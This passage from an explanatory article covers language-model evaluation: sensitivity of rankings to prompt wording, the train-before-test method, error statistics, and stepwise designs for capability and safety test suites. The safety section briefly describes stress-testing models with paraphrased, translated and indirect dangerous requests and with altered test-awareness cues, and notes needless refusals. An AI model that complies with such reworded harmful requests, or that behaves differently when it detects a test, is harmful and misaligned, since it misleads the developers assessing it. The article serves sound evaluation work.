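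For a developer who can choose one fixed prompt, the best score matters more, and A leads 90 to 78. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a compromise for platforms with many applications. It multiplies a model's best score by one minus the gap between its best and average scores. A gets 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77, and B gets 0.78 × 0.94, or about 0.73. A still leads, but by much less. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the best prompt on new items, since the highest of many scores is partly luck.

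### Training every model for the test first

Some rankings may disagree because the models were prepared differently. A model that saw many school science questions in training has an advantage on a science test, even if another model would overtake it if both had the same practice. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) removed part of this advantage by giving every model the same practice.

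The experiment covered 61 models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. For each benchmark, every model was fine-tuned (trained a little further) on the same training questions and then tested on different ones. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

Before fine-tuning, the tau between the rankings on two benchmarks averaged 0.52, so about 24% of model pairs changed order from one benchmark to the other. After fine-tuning, tau averaged 0.76, and that share fell to 12%. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, for example, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

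To check whether the fine-tuning itself had made the models more alike, the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. For base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the later benchmark rankings. The agreement therefore seems to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, tau was only 0.51, so the evidence is weaker. The researchers expected this, because instruction tuning improves benchmark scores but makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

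The improvement may also be smaller on other benchmarks. The researchers left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Fine-tuning teaches a model the expected answer format as well as the subject, so part of the gain may come from removing differences in format.

Train-before-test measures how well a model can perform after fine-tuning, not how it performs as released. This is useful for a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data, but not for one that will use the model unchanged. Fine-tuning would also defeat the purpose of most safety tests, since it would show how well a model can learn to refuse dangerous requests instead of whether the released version refuses them.

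Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend using both kinds of test. They warn against relying only on a benchmark that resembles the intended use, because even benchmarks for the same skill rank models differently and none matches an application exactly. This is a good argument against choosing a ready-made benchmark by its subject, but a weaker one against testing on a sample of a company's own requests. Their method can also be hard to use, because some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions.

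### Why more items don't cure a single wording

A suite with realistic conditions and sensible weights can still rank models in the wrong order because it words its instructions in only one way. Suppose a change of wording typically shifts the gap between two models by 3 points, and the gap has a standard deviation of 50 points across items. On one item, the gap is 100 points if only the first model is right, −100 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. A standard deviation of about 50 is therefore realistic, since it arises when exactly one model is right on a quarter of the items.

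With k wordings and n items, the standard error of the measured gap is

√(3²/k + 50²/n)

| Wordings | Items | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 |

With one wording, the error can never fall below 3 points, however many items are added, because every new item has the same shift. Ten wordings with 1,000 items give a more accurate result. If each wording is used for a different 100 of those items, each model still gives only 1,000 answers, and the error is still about 1.8 points.

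The smaller error means a buyer can trust the order more. Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points, and there was no reason beforehand to expect either to be better. The chance that B is really ahead, over all the wordings and items the test could have used, is about 19% with one wording and 5% with ten. If someone repeated the test with new wordings and items, the order would reverse more often than that, about one time in four with one wording and one in eight with ten, because the repeat has its own error.

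Running the same test again helps less. Suppose random differences between runs account for 900 of the item variance of 2,500. Even endless repeats with one wording and 1,000 items would lower the error only from 3.4 to 3.3 points.

The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample of those that matter to the user. This is optimistic if one language model wrote them all, because its paraphrases may share a style that suits one of the two models. If that shared style accounts for 4 of the wording variance of 9, ten wordings leave an error of about 2.6 points instead of 1.8. Using several writers, including real users, would reduce this error. The figure of 3 points must also be estimated, and an estimate from ten wordings is uncertain by about a quarter.

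### A capability test, step by step

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers employees' questions from its staff handbook, and it has 1,000 questions with known answers. It could build a test as follows.

1. List the transformations. Employees may write formally or tersely, make typing errors, or put background details before or after the question. For each change, the designer decides whether the correct answer should stay the same and whether the company will know the condition in advance. The first decision separates rewordings from new tasks, and the second determines which results to average and which to report separately.
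2. Verify equivalence. Two people who haven't seen any model's answers read each new version and write down the correct answer. "How much leave do I get?" isn't equivalent to a question about full-time staff if part-time staff get less. The designer can either restore the missing detail or move the item to a separate set, where asking for clarification counts as correct. An audit based on agreement among models can suggest which versions to reread.
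3. Cross the transformations with the items. Every model answers the same questions in the same versions. With a formal and a terse style, and five wordings of each, the full design takes 10,000 answers per model. A cheaper design uses one formal and one terse wording of each question, spread evenly over the five, and takes 2,000.
4. Measure run-to-run noise. Each model answers perhaps 200 of the questions five times in exactly the same form. If answers vary as much between these repeats as between wordings, the wording probably isn't what changes them.
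5. Report the chance that each pair of models swaps places. The designer calculates the error of every gap from the variation between wordings and between items, and publishes the resulting chance next to the ranking. Models that are likely to swap should share a rank.
6. Add a slice matched to use. This could be 300 questions drawn at random from what employees really asked, with no editing. They show what share of requests are terse, which supplies the weights for the deployment average. They also show whether the ranking on the constructed questions holds for real ones.

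With 300 questions, the gap between two models has an error of about 2.9 points, so the slice can't separate models with close scores, but it can reveal a large mismatch between the constructed and real questions. If model A leads by 8 points on the constructed questions and trails by 8 on the real ones, the company should trust the real ones for this purpose and look for a condition missing from its list.

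The second step matters more when a test uses few wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues checked their automatic paraphrases by hand and found that about 10% were faulty for the simple language exercises and 16% for the reasoning problems. Removing these hardly changed the rankings by average score, with taus of about 0.98 between the old and new rankings. A typical task had nearly 200 wordings or more, so the faulty ones had little effect on the average. In a test with five wordings, one faulty wording makes up a fifth of the average and can determine the worst case by itself.

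### A safety test, step by step

A safety test needs the same steps, but several of them work differently. Suppose a developer has 400 requests for dangerous help and 400 harmless requests on similar subjects. The harmless requests keep a model from getting a perfect result by refusing everything.

The transformations might include paraphrases, translations, indirect questions, and changes to the scaffold and cues that the model is taking a test. People check that each new version of a dangerous request asks for equally harmful help. They also check that harmless requests stay harmless, since a careless translation could turn a question about cleaning products into one about poison.

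Every model then receives every request in the same forms. The developer has the judge mark the same responses under several versions of its instructions. People mark the responses on which the verdicts differ, as well as a random sample of all responses. The random sample is necessary because the judge can give the same wrong verdict under every version.

To measure noise, the developer also sends the original wording as many times as there are forms, at the temperature of the real product.

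For dangerous requests, the developer should report the average failure rate across the forms, weighted by how often people use each form. The developer should also report the union of failures, which counts every request that draws a harmful response in at least one form.

If a release decision depends on a limit, the developer should also report the chance that the model exceeds it. Suppose the limit allows 10% of requests to draw a harmful response in at least one form, and 32 of the 400 requests, or 8%, do. The standard error from the choice of requests is about 1.4 points, so there is roughly a 7% chance that the true rate is above the limit. Mistakes by the judge would add to that uncertainty.

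The part of the suite matched to actual use consists of real conversations with identifying details removed. It shows how often ordinary users run into problems, including needless refusals, but it would miss most rare disasters, so the developer still needs the constructed requests.
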